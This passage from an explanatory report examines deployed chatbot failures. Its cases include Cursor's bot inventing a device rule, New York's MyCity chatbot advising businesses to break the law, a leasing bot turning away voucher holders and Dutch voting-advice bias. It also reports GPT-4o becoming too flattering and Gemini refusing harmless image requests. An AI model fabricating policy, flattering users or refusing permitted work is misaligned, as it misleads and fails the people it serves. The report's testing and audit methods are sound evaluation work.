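Truell did not explain why the chatbot had invented the rule. Most likely, it filled a gap in its information with a plausible answer. A fault that Cursor had not yet diagnosed was causing the logouts, so the explanation could not have been in any support document, and a limit on devices is a common reason for such logouts at other companies.

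The label was a sensible remedy because a customer who knows that software wrote an email has a reason to ask for confirmation. In *Liability for AI* (2026), the lawyer Marian Klingebiel notes that from August 2026 EU law requires companies to tell people when they are communicating with an AI. But a label would not have stopped the false answer. Cursor could also have held back any reply that announced a restriction until software had matched it to a published policy or an employee had approved it. That would delay the small share of emails that are most likely to make a customer leave.

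### Authority to put a mistake right

Companies can settle most of these disputes long before a court decides who is liable. In June 2026, a BMW dealership in Toronto had to decide whether to honour its chatbot's offer of C$27,162.79 for a customer's car. The chatbot had confused the amount the customer owed with the amount the dealer was willing to pay. The sales manager blamed the error on a miscommunication by an employee. According to The Drive, the dealership reinstated the offer after CBC News contacted it.

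A customer should not need a journalist's help to get a chatbot's promise honoured. A deployer can let its support staff honour these promises up to a fixed amount when the customer has a screenshot or the log confirms the conversation. With a limit of $1,000, the Air Canada representative who admitted the chatbot's "misleading words" could have paid Moffatt the same day. The company should record each payment with the chatbot's exact words, so that whoever maintains the chatbot can correct the answer and look for other customers who received it.

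## Measuring accuracy after launch: New York City's MyCity chatbot

Air Canada could have found its chatbot's mistake by comparing one reply with one web page, but a city has thousands of rules, and people ask about them in ways that nobody can list in advance. A city therefore has to measure how often its chatbot is wrong. New York City measured the accuracy of its MyCity chatbot and claimed a rate of more than 95%. The city's Comptroller, an elected official who audits city agencies, calculated a lower rate using a different denominator.

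### The launch and the first outside tests

Mayor Eric Adams launched the chatbot in October 2023 as a pilot on a new city website for business owners. The NYC Mayor's Office promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages" in *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (2023). The city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) was in charge of the chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service. According to Government Technology, the city tried to prevent misinformation by restricting the chatbot to text from the Department of Small Business Services.

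On 29 March 2024, the news outlets The Markup, THE CITY and Documented published their tests of the chatbot. These are some of the errors that The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* describes:

| Question | Chatbot's answer | The law in New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Can an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| Must landlords accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or their family lives |
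| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, since a 2020 law |
| Can a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not if the tenant has lived there for 30 days |

Restricting the chatbot's sources did not prevent these errors, and the answer about tips suggests one reason. Wilkins, in *Mamdani Shuts Down NYC's Disastrous AI Chatbot*, quotes a reply in which the chatbot correctly stated that employers must report their workers' tips, then concluded that "therefore" an employer could take a portion of them. The conclusion does not follow, because the reporting rule does not determine who keeps the tips.

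The chatbot's answers also varied. It once told a Markup reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but it gave the wrong answer to all ten Markup staff members who asked the same question. When Quartz later asked about tenants on rental assistance, the chatbot answered correctly.

The reporters chose subjects on which a mistake could hurt someone, so we can't use their tests to estimate what share of all answers were wrong. The tests do show that the chatbot gave illegal advice in response to ordinary questions. Nobody has documented a business acting on that advice, although a restaurant owners' association heard from a member who had noticed errors.

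### Warnings in place of repair

Adams kept the chatbot online. "It's wrong in some areas, and we've got to fix it," he told reporters on 2 April, according to Reuters' *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws* (2024). He argued that technology has to go into "the real environment to iron out the kinks".

He had a point, since real users ask questions that testers don't think of. But a pilot can be small, as GOV.UK Chat's was. New York opened its pilot to anyone who visited an official website, and by September 2024 more than 19,000 people had queried the chatbot, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Launch and features of the MyCity business portal* (2024).

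The city's quickest change was to the warning. The page originally carried a small note that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". After the tests, the city described the chatbot more prominently as "a beta product" and told users to check its answers against the links provided and not to treat them as legal or professional advice.

The Markup had found that the chatbot often gave no links. When its reporters asked whether they could use the chatbot for professional business advice, it answered yes (*Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, The Markup). The city had apparently changed the page without making sure that the chatbot's replies agreed with it.

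More bad answers followed within days. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses*, reports that the chatbot said an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. It also said a restaurant could serve cheese with rat bites if it assessed the damage and told customers. On 4 April, Reuters found that the chatbot still gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour, although it had risen to $16, and still told shops they could refuse cash. The Markup had published the error about cash six days earlier. The city could have blocked questions about refusing cash and sent users to the right page while it looked for a lasting fix.

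The warning was little practical help to users, whatever legal protection it gave the city. Andrew Rigie, who heads the restaurant owners' association, told Reuters that having to go back to his lawyers after asking the chatbot a question "defeats the purpose".

Software companies use "beta" for a stage of testing that ends when the product is good enough to release. OTI later told the Comptroller's auditors that it had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta. By then the label was a permanent warning, and there was no standard for removing it.

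### Changes without published results

New York City government's *2024 Compliance Report for Local Law 94 of 2022* lists several rounds of changes to the chatbot's prompts and settings in April 2024, a move to the model GPT-4 Turbo in May and another to GPT-4o in June. The city wrote that each had "improved response quality", but gave no figures. The first listed work on measurement came in August, ten months after the launch, when OTI added a way to classify questions and changed its metrics dashboard.

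The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) acknowledges that some answers improved. The city also appeared to limit the kinds of questions the chatbot would answer. This restriction is a sensible way to reduce illegal advice, but it can leave more legitimate questions unanswered, so the city needed to count those too.

In September 2024, the city's technology chief, Matthew Fraser, told the City Council that OTI planned to extend the chatbot beyond business topics, citing positive feedback from business owners (citymeetings.nyc, *Future updates and expansion of MyCity's chatbot capabilities*, 2024). A month later, a council member asked another official, Alex Foard, whether the chatbot had access to changes in city policy as they happened. Foard replied that he couldn't speak to the specific data it was using (citymeetings.nyc, *Council Member Bottcher questions OTI about city's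 small business chatbot accuracy*, 2024). After the mistake about the minimum wage, someone at the hearing should have been able to answer.

OTI expanded the chatbot in March 2025 by adding articles from 311, the city's general information service, on subjects such as parking and rubbish collection.

### Which questions count

The Comptroller published *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* on 30 December 2025. It covers the whole MyCity project, of which the chatbot was a small part and on which the city had spent more than $100 million. The auditors examined OTI's reports on the chatbot for July and August 2025 and tested the chatbot themselves.

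The city's Office of Technology and Innovation told the auditors that the chatbot's accuracy was consistently above 95%. It had divided the number of accurate answers by the number of user prompts "recorded" in its report, which was smaller than the number of questions users had asked. When the auditors divided by all the questions instead, they got rates between 84.8% and 92.7% for August.

Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, 900 of them are recorded, and the chatbot answers 860 accurately. For the same answers, OTI's method gives an accuracy of 95.6% (860 ÷ 900), and the auditors' method gives 86% (860 ÷ 1,000).

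The published rates also allow a rough estimate of how many questions OTI left out. If OTI's rate was at least 95% and the auditors' was 84.8%, the record contained at most 89% of the questions (0.848 ÷ 0.95), so at least one in ten was missing.

The auditors did not explain why. OTI's name for the smaller count ends in "Q&R", which may stand for "questions and responses", so OTI may have excluded questions that didn't get a proper response. In that case, OTI measured how often the chatbot was right when it answered. Users also need to know how likely they are to get a correct answer at all. The auditors' denominator isn't perfect either, because it may include spam and jokes that the chatbot was right to decline.

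Even the lower rates may overstate the chatbot's accuracy. OTI left answers it categorised as "Room for Improvement" out of its accuracy rate. The auditors changed only the denominator and kept OTI's judgement of which answers were accurate, so their figures are not an independent test of the chatbot.

One of OTI's weekly reports analyzed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered. The chatbot failed to answer 23 of them (48%), including questions about who the mayor was and how to apply for childcare. It responded to several questions about city government by saying that its knowledge was "currently limited to New York City government topics".

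The analysis shows that OTI had evidence of the problem in its own files while it was reporting accuracy above 95%. We can't conclude from it that the chatbot failed to answer half of all legitimate questions, because the auditors did not explain how OTI chose the 48. Staff may have picked out likely failures to study.

### Who rates an answer

The dispute over users' feedback was also about which denominator to use. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 70 people rated an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Fifty of the 70 ratings (71.4%) were negative. OTI instead calculated negative feedback as a share of all responses, which came to around 2.25%.

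Fifty divided by 2,200 is about 2.3%, so OTI almost certainly got its figure by dividing the negative ratings by all the questions. This counts everyone who did not press a button as satisfied. The New York City Comptroller pointed out that OTI's own weekly reports had calculated negative feedback as a share of the people who gave a rating.

If we assume one rating per question, about 2,130 questions had no rating. OTI's figure of 2.3% is the lowest possible share of answers that disappointed users, and it is correct only if everyone who left a question unrated was happy with the answer. The share would be 99% if all of them were unhappy.

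The 71.4% is not a good estimate of dissatisfaction either, because the 70 people chose to respond. Someone who gets a useless answer has more reason to press a button than someone who gets what they wanted and leaves. Here is an invented case in which only a fifth of answers disappoint users, but unhappy users are ten times as likely to leave a rating:

| | Happy with the answer | Unhappy with the answer |
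|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,760 | 440 |
| Share who leave a rating | 1.14% | 11.4% |
| Ratings | 20 | 50 |

The ratings are 71% negative, as in New York, although 80% of the answers satisfied the person who asked. To find the real satisfaction rate, OTI could have asked a random sample of users for a rating and followed up with those who did not reply.

Satisfaction is also a poor measure of accuracy. A shopkeeper who wants to stop taking cash may be pleased with a chatbot that wrongly says this is legal. OpenAI had a similar problem with thumbs-up ratings, which did not show that GPT-4o had become too flattering. The number of complaints is no better. The city received only 16 questions or complaints about the whole business website in 2024, when reporters repeatedly found its chatbot advising businesses to do things that were illegal.

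### The same question twice

The auditors asked the chatbot whether a restaurant could leave its rubbish five feet from its property line. It replied that it had no information, but gave a detailed answer when they asked again.

A generative chatbot can give different answers to the same question because the software usually picks each word partly at random from the likely ones. Changes to the documents can also affect the answer, and OTI was still updating the chatbot's data. When the auditors raised the problem, OTI officials acknowledged it and replied that generative AI doesn't always produce consistent information. The auditors accepted that this may be true, but cited the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, a federal standard that calls for AI systems to be reliable and consistent.

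The chatbot's answers also seemed to depend on how a question was worded. The question "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" did not get an informative response, but the chatbot gave a detailed one when the auditors changed the ending to "5 year old kid". Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also affected the result. The auditors warned that this could disadvantage people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language.

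That is a serious concern, but the published examples don't prove it. The chatbot could give different replies to identical questions, so it might have answered the first version of the camp question on a second try. To separate the effect of wording from chance, the auditors would have needed to ask each version many times. If the chatbot answered one version 17 times out of 20 and the other 6 times out of 20, the wording would almost certainly explain the difference. A test for discrimination between groups of users needs the same repetition.

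OTI's weekly reviews were unlikely to find this fault, because a reviewer who reads each answer once can judge whether it is correct but can't see what the chatbot would have replied to the same question a minute later. The auditors noted that OTI's August report recorded no inconsistent responses, and questioned the report's reliability. Their account is a little confusing, because elsewhere they list inconsistent responses among the problems in the July and August reports.

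### What the agency replied

OTI disagreed with all seven of the audit's recommendations. Most concerned planning, contracts and childcare applications. The one about the quality of the chatbot's answers called for structured red teaming to find inaccurate and inconsistent responses.

In its written response to the New York City Comptroller's audit, the city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) said it already did red teaming and reviewed the chatbot's answers every week for accuracy and bias. It put the chatbot's accuracy at 95% to 99%, with "nearly zero hallucinations". As evidence of its testing, OTI gave the auditors a one-page summary of a test from 2023. The auditors could not tell from the summary whether anyone had tested for inconsistent answers or how often testing took place.

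OTI also objected that the auditors relied on "isolated examples without proportional context". This objection is partly fair, since the auditors cautioned that their test results could not be projected onto all of the chatbot's answers. But OTI had the full logs and was in the best position to provide that context. The overall rates it offered left out unanswered questions and counted silence as approval.

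As with accuracy, the auditors and OTI judged the chatbot's speed by different standards. OTI's tests found that the chat feature took more than 24 seconds to load. It failed under the auditors' choice, the city's standard for simple pages, which is an average of under three seconds. It passed under OTI's, which classed the step as a complex transaction with a limit of 30 seconds.

### The closure

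Zohran Mamdani became mayor on 1 January 2026, two days after the Comptroller published the audit. At a press conference on 28 January, he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said the city could save money by cutting it, according to Vice's *NYC's New Mayor Is Killing the City's Faulty, Sketchy Chatbot* (2026). He put its cost at around half a million dollars, a tiny part of the city's $12 billion budget gap.

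His spokesperson confirmed that week that the city would take the chatbot down, but had no date. It was offline by 4 February, though the exact day is not public. The Markup reported that day that a notice on the chatbot's page announced the end of the "beta test" and sent visitors to the city's main website. In July 2026, Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026) still described the chatbot as "since-abandoned".

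The chatbot stayed online for about 22 months after reporters first published its illegal advice. Its accuracy figures do not seem to have prompted the closure, which might not have happened without a change of mayor and a budget gap. The spokesperson said that a member of the mayor's transition team had seen the press reports and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money.

### A better measurement

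A city could reliably measure the accuracy of a chatbot like MyCity with modest staff time. MyCity received about 250 questions a week in the summer of 2025. If each answer took three minutes to grade, specialists in housing, employment and business rules could have graded them all in about 13 hours a week. A busier service can grade a random sample. If it graded 400 answers and found about 90% accurate, the margin of error would be roughly three percentage points.

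The graders should sort each reply into one of four groups: correct, wrong, rightly declined or wrongly declined. The city can then publish the count for each group and the total number of questions, so that nobody can improve the result by leaving out failures. Two people should grade some of the same replies independently, because a high accuracy rate means little if graders disagree about which replies are correct.

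A random sample may contain few questions on subjects where a wrong answer could do harm, so the city also needs a fixed list of such questions, with answers approved by its lawyers. The list should include the questions about tips, vouchers and cash. Staff should test the chatbot on the list before every change to the model or prompt, and again whenever a law changes.

Staff should ask the chatbot each question several times. If it gets a question wrong 30% of the time, a single test will miss the fault 70% of the time. Five tests will all miss it about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). They should also reword the questions using real users' spelling, grammar and languages, and repeat each version enough times to rule out chance.

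Errors then need weights, because telling an employer to fire someone who complains of harassment is much worse than failing to name the mayor. In this invented example, a needless refusal counts as 1 and advice to break the law as 50:

| Per 1,000 questions | Needless refusals | Illegal advice | Accuracy | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an update | 40 | 2 | 95.8% | 140 |
| After an update | 20 | 6 | 97.4% | 320 |

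The update makes the chatbot more accurate but more than twice as harmful. People can reasonably disagree about the weights, so the city should set them before seeing the results.

Finally, the city should decide in advance which results require action and name someone with the authority to take it. After one confirmed answer that recommends breaking the law, the city could close that subject the same day and link to the official page instead. If the chatbot gives illegal advice on several subjects in one week, the city could take the whole chatbot offline until it passes the fixed list again. Under that rule, the city would have taken MyCity offline as soon as The Markup published its tests in March 2024.

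## Detecting bias across many conversations

Bias in a chatbot is usually visible only when averages for different groups of people are compared, because each reply looks reasonable on its own. An overall accuracy rate does not show whether the chatbot serves some people worse than others. Some bias is obvious from a single reply, as it was in Grok's antisemitic posts.

Suppose a phone company lets its chatbot offer customers a £10 credit after an outage. The chatbot offers the credit in 300 of 1,000 conversations with customers who have typically English names, and in 240 of 1,000 with customers who have typically Pakistani names. A reviewer who opens one of the 760 refusals in the second group will find a polite message that follows company policy. Reading a few transcripts from each group would do little to reveal the difference either, because the chatbot also refused 700 customers in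 the first group.

The totals are a good reason to investigate, but they don't prove bias. Customers in the second group may have had shorter outages or asked for the credit less often. To rule out such explanations, the company has to compare requests that differ only in the customer's group.

### The paired test

In a paired test, a tester sends the chatbot two versions of the same request that differ only in a name, a dialect or a stated trait such as age, then compares the replies. The method comes from labour economics. Researchers sent employers otherwise identical résumés, and those with White-sounding names received more call-backs, as Young and Matthews (2026) recount in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*

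The phone company could take 300 real complaints about outages, remove the personal details and make one copy of each for every name in the test. It would keep the model, system prompt and account history the same, and send the copies in random order. Graders would then judge the replies with the names blanked out.

Each group needs several names, because a name suggests more than ethnicity. If the only English name in the test is Doris, the chatbot may be responding to the customer's apparent age.

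The tester also has to send each version more than once. A generative chatbot can give different answers to the same request, as MyCity's did. Young and Matthews call the rate at which this happens the noise floor. They cite measurements of an AI agent for clinical work that took a different action in 8.7% of identical repeats. The rate was 2.2% for decisions about intensive care and 17.9% for caution over controlled drugs. If changing a patient's name altered 18% of that agent's decisions about controlled drugs, the name might have had no effect.

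A count of changed answers also doesn't show which group the changes favour. If a chatbot changes ten decisions in favour of each group, it is unreliable but favours neither on average. The phone company should therefore compare how often each group gets the credit.

Some differences are justified. If the stated trait is pregnancy and the question is about a medicine, the two replies ought to differ. The tester should decide which differences the task justifies before seeing any results.

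### How many conversations a test needs

When a harm is rare, a small test will probably miss a difference between groups. To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, a tester needs roughly this many conversations in each group:

n = (zα/2 + zβ)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The first z depends on how often the tester is willing to report a difference that does not exist. At the usual 5% level, it is 1.96. The second depends on the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference. For 80% power, it is 0.84. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results vary by chance.

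Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply to 1% of one group and 2% of another:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² = 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

The test therefore takes about 4,600 conversations in total. The number needed changes quickly with the rates:

| Rates in the two groups | Conversations per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,300 |
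| 0.1% and 0.2% | About 23,500 |

The formula assumes that the conversations are independent. A tester who sends 50 requests 46 times each gets 2,300 conversations, but they cover only 50 situations and may not represent the rest of the chatbot's work. If both groups send the same requests, the tester can compare the replies in pairs. Differences between easy and hard requests then cancel out, so fewer conversations are usually enough.

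Testing many groups at once produces false alarms. A company that makes 20 comparisons at the 5% significance level should expect about one apparent difference even if its chatbot treats everyone equally. Researchers correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each comparison.

### A leasing chatbot that turned away voucher holders

A paired test can find bias only in traits the tester thinks to vary. In one American housing case, changing the customer's name would probably have revealed nothing.

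A housing choice voucher, or Section 8 voucher, is a government subsidy that helps people on low incomes pay rent. Elizabeth Richardson, a Black woman with a voucher, tried to rent a home at a complex in Wheeling, Illinois, managed by Harbor Group. According to Open Communities (2024), a fair-housing charity near Chicago, the chatbot on Harbor Group's website told her that the company would not accept her voucher. The software company PERQ had supplied the chatbot.

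Open Communities investigated for more than six months and sued both companies in federal court in September 2023. Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023) alleges that the companies used "preprogrammed" AI to detect voucher holders and turn them all away. The Daily Northwestern's *Illinois housing management companies to settle with Open Communities* (2024) adds that the rejected renters had first used the property website Trulia. If the allegation is right, the chatbot applied a rule that somebody had given it, not a prejudice it had picked up from its training data.

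Accounts of the scale differ. The charity wrote that it had investigated the chatbot's statements at over 100 properties, while WBEZ's *Lawsuit alleges AI was used to discriminate against renters using housing vouchers* refers to over 100 automated refusals, which could all have come from a few buildings.

Illinois bans landlords from discriminating by source of income, so a single transcript could have alerted a reviewer who knew the law. MyCity's wrong answer on vouchers was just as easy to check against the rules. The racial effect is harder to see in a transcript, because the chatbot seems to have refused every voucher holder regardless of race. But according to Open Communities, African Americans make up 78% of voucher holders in Illinois and 85% in the Chicago area.

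An invented example shows how the same rule can affect two groups very differently:

| | Black enquirers | Other enquirers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 300 | 700 |
| Number with a voucher | 90 | 35 |
| Share refused under a blanket ban | 30% | 5% |

US fair-housing law can prohibit a policy that has an unjustified discriminatory effect, even if nobody intended it. To find such an effect, a deployer has to compare outcomes across real applicants as well as run paired tests. The tests should also vary whatever the deployer's rules depend on, in this case by asking the same question with and without mentioning a voucher.

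The parties settled in January 2024. Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement* quotes the terms:

| Party | What it agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Harbor Group | Not deny voucher applicants housing based solely on their source of income |
| Harbor Group | Report voucher applications and denials to the charity for two years, in Illinois and seven other states |
| PERQ | Not provide any client with a leasing chatbot whose replies break the law by automatically denying housing to voucher holders |
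| All three | Work out suitable replies to questions about vouchers |

PERQ's promise covers all its clients, which matters because a supplier can repeat the same fault across many landlords. The reporting duty is useful because a count of denials would show whether voucher holders were still being turned away, whereas Harbor Group could have passed a check of the chatbot's wording by making it more polite.

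The companies admitted no wrongdoing and said they had settled "solely to avoid the cost of additional litigation". The amount of any payment is confidential. Unlike most research on chatbot bias, Richardson's case involves a real customer with a specific complaint, but no court decided whether the chatbot had discriminated against her.

### Names and current models

Young and Matthews review several earlier studies in which language models treated people differently because of their names. In one, the models gave less favourable advice for names associated with racial minorities and women, and names associated with Black women fared worst across 42 versions of the prompt. Tests published in 2026 found more mixed results.

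Young and Matthews studied decisions about pain, because research has repeatedly found that American patients from racial minorities receive less pain relief than White patients. They gave models written cases, such as a kidney stone or a broken thigh bone, each with a patient of every combination of four races and two sexes. Some versions stated the patient's race and sex, and others gave only a name. Their larger study covered 17 models in 24 configurations, including small commercial models from 2025 such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

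The researchers made 1,386 comparisons in that study. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about 69 apparent differences, and no difference remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The evidence is strongest for pain ratings, where they could rule out any difference of more than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. It is weaker for opioids, because their smaller study, of four models and six cases, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, which would matter a great deal to patients.

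The choice of model and settings made far more difference than the patient's identity. The White male patient used for comparison received the high opioid dose in 6% of replies from one configuration and 93% from another. The software and prompt format also varied, so the models were not the only cause. Deployers should therefore repeat bias tests after every change to the model or settings.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) covers hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only by name. The researchers chose their main comparisons before collecting data. According to Young and Matthews's summary, none of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction. Whether a model was asked to rate applications or rank them could affect the result as much as the names did.

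A badly designed test can easily find bias that isn't there, as one set of hiring results shows. In a part of the study where names and applications were not fully matched, applications with Black names scored 2.96 on average and those with White names 3.39. When every application appeared under both kinds of name, both averages were 3.18, so the gap had come from differences between the applications. The researchers also planted known disparities in some of the data to test whether their method would detect them, which is a sensible check before trusting a result of "no difference".

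*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) did find bias. It tested six models that run on a user's own computer by having them fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. Across 300,000 responses, the models preferred names that were older, more popular, White and less stereotypically male. Gender had the largest effect and race the smallest. A support chatbot almost never has to choose between two customers' names, so these preferences are weak evidence about the service customers receive.

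*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten bias tests to ten leading models and found that the tests agreed no better than chance on which model was most biased. With one weak test excluded, agreement was 0.05 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). This suggests that deployers cannot avoid the problem by buying the least biased model, because nobody can reliably identify it. A supplier can therefore find a test on which its model does well, and a bank or landlord can learn little about its own chatbot from the result.

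### Dialect and spelling

Customers don't always give a name, and few mention their race, but everyone writes in some dialect. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) reviews the earlier research and tests a chatbot already in public use.

In the best-known earlier study, from 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pairs of tweets, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and asked about the people who wrote them. The models associated the writers of the African American English tweets with more negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and more criminality.

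Harvey and colleagues found that the crowdworkers who wrote the standard versions from the original tweets had often made the text more formal or removed swear words. When the researchers searched the pairs for common swear words, the original contained more in over 10% of them. Some of the models' harsher judgements may have been a response to the swearing. This comparison could therefore have exaggerated any dialect bias, but the flaw does not show that the models were free of it. The study also tested judgements that no customer-service chatbot has to make, such as a criminal sentence for a tweet's author.

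Their own test was much closer to customer service. It used Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, which answers questions about products. The researchers took example questions that Amazon had published and used software based on linguists' records to rewrite them in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. They also prepared versions in lower case, without punctuation and with typing errors. They entered the resulting 720 prompts by hand in the Amazon app.

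Rufus gave lower-quality answers to prompts in these dialects than to those in standard English, and typing errors made the problem worse. In one example, someone viewing a jacket asked "is this jacket machine washable?" and Rufus correctly described the fabric and how to wash it. When the question was reworded as "this here jacket machine washable?", Rufus offered links to other jackets. A reviewer who saw only the second conversation might have thought it was an ordinary misunderstanding.

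This is good evidence of a fault in a real product, though the customers were simulated. The software applies grammatical rules to a finished sentence, and people who speak a dialect may write differently when they message a shop. Native speakers had checked the software's output for every dialect in the test except Singaporean English. Harvey and colleagues would prefer to recruit speakers to write their own questions, but that costs more.

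More capable models may not solve the problem on their own. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026), a version of Google's Gemini Flash that reasons before answering was particularly good at recognising features of the dialect. But when people compared the models' conversational replies, they clearly preferred a small GPT model's. The researchers concluded that recognising a dialect does not by itself lead a model to treat its speakers fairly.

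### Voting advice in the Netherlands

A chatbot can also favour some viewpoints over others. Before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), tested four chatbots as voting advisers: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025, *Fact check*).

Two Dutch websites, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, ask voters to respond to political statements and show which parties agree with them. *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), explains how the AP used statements from these sites to build 200 voter profiles matching each party in parliament. The AP then asked the chatbots to name the best three parties for each profile. The test had an unusually clear right answer, since a good adviser should have put the Christian Democrats first for a profile that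 matched them.

*AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) reports that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. Fifteen parties had won seats at the previous election, so with equal numbers of profiles for each party, correct advice would have put those two first in about 13% of cases. Four parties, including the Christian Democrats, almost never came first, even for profiles that matched them exactly.

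The Dutch data protection authority (AP) described a "vacuum-cleaner effect" in chatbots' voting advice, in which they recommended one party on each side of the political spectrum to nearly every voter with views close to it. Most of the individual answers would have looked reasonable. A reviewer who saw a chatbot recommend GroenLinks-PvdA to a left-wing voter, for example, would have had no reason to object.

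Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, suggested that language models may favor a prominent party on the user's side of the political spectrum as a safe choice, and that they can fail to distinguish parties with similar views. That explanation fits most of the results, but the chatbots also recommended JA21, a fairly new right-wing party with less media coverage, surprisingly often.

The 56% comes from test profiles, so it does not estimate how many Dutch users would have received this advice. The AP gave every party the same number of profiles, whereas real voters are concentrated in the larger parties. Polls had put the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA in the lead, so recommending one of them would have been correct for a larger share of real voters than of test profiles. The AP established that the chatbots gave bad advice to test profiles and warned that voters could receive the same advice,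 but it did not measure whether anyone changed their vote.

Researchers in Denmark reached a similar conclusion using a candidate questionnaire from the country's 2022 election. Stephanie Brandl, who led the study, said that all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026).

The AP wanted suppliers to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice. In February 2026, it wrote that the measures suppliers had announced to do this often failed. Anyone can check whether a chatbot refuses, but voters then lose a tool that some find helpful. The German project Wahl.Chat tried an alternative before the February 2025 election. Its chatbot drew its answers from party manifestos, attributed each position to the party and told users when a manifesto did not cover a subject.

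People disagree about whether a politically neutral chatbot should give both sides equal space, follow the balance of expert opinion or avoid the subject, and each standard would produce a different bias score from the same replies. The AP avoided much of this dispute by testing whether advice matched a voter's stated views, which supporters of any party can accept as a fair test. Answers to a question such as which party would manage the economy best can't be checked this way, so a deployer should publish its standard before testing and have people with different politics grade the replies.

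### Real customers and missing data

Firms can run paired tests without knowing their customers' ethnicity, because the tester assigns the names. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), by researchers at OpenAI, describes a test that keeps the user's message the same, changes only the name that the chatbot has stored, and compares many replies to each version. The researchers acknowledged that this misses differences between groups in writing style and in the subjects they ask about. A chatbot could therefore treat every name equally and still fail customers who mostly ask about a benefit that its documents cover badly.

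To detect bias, a firm has to compare real conversations across groups of customers, but it often does not know which group a customer belongs to. It can ask a sample of customers in a survey, though some will decline and those who answer may not be typical. It can also guess from names or addresses, but wrong guesses make a real difference between groups look smaller.

Suppose a chatbot fails 10% of one group and 20% of another, the groups are equal in size, and the firm assigns one customer in five to the wrong group. The first group's measured failure rate will be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%, and the second's will be 18%. The measured gap is therefore 6 points instead of 10, and by the formula above, the firm needs about 550 conversations per group to detect it, up from about 200.

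Some useful comparisons need no sensitive data. A firm can compare how often its chatbot resolves the problem for customers who write in different languages, make many spelling mistakes or hold a voucher. Whichever groups it compares, it should check what happened to the customer, such as whether they got the refund or had to call, as well as the tone of the reply. A paired test can then show whether the chatbot caused any difference the firm finds.

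Most research on names and dialects measures bias in replies to invented people. A deployer that can reproduce a fault in such tests should fix it without waiting for customers to suffer. But test scores are not enough to estimate how many customers have lost money or a home, and should not be presented as such an estimate.

### Gemini and a correction that went too far

A firm that tries to remove bias from a chatbot can introduce a new fault. In February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot a feature for creating images of people. Within weeks, users complained that it gave historical figures the wrong race. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke". Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

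Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan published the company's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, on 23 February (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had wanted the feature to work for users all over the world, and that someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. The company therefore tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Over time, the model also became more cautious than Google had intended and refused some harmless requests.

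Here, unlike in the Dutch test, real users received the faulty output, and Google admitted the fault. The harm was false or offensive images and refused requests. Raghavan did not describe how Google tested the feature before launch or say how often the errors occurred. He promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned but did not say what standard it would have to meet.

Google could have found the problem with a test that covered both kinds of request. These examples are based on Raghavan's:

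| Request | Correct result | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Football players | A range of people over many images | Nearly everyone has the same ethnicity |
| A Black teacher in a classroom | A Black teacher | Gemini refuses or shows someone else |
| A white veterinarian with a dog | A white veterinarian | Gemini refuses or shows someone else |
| People in a particular historical setting | People who fit the setting | Gemini adds a range that is historically false |

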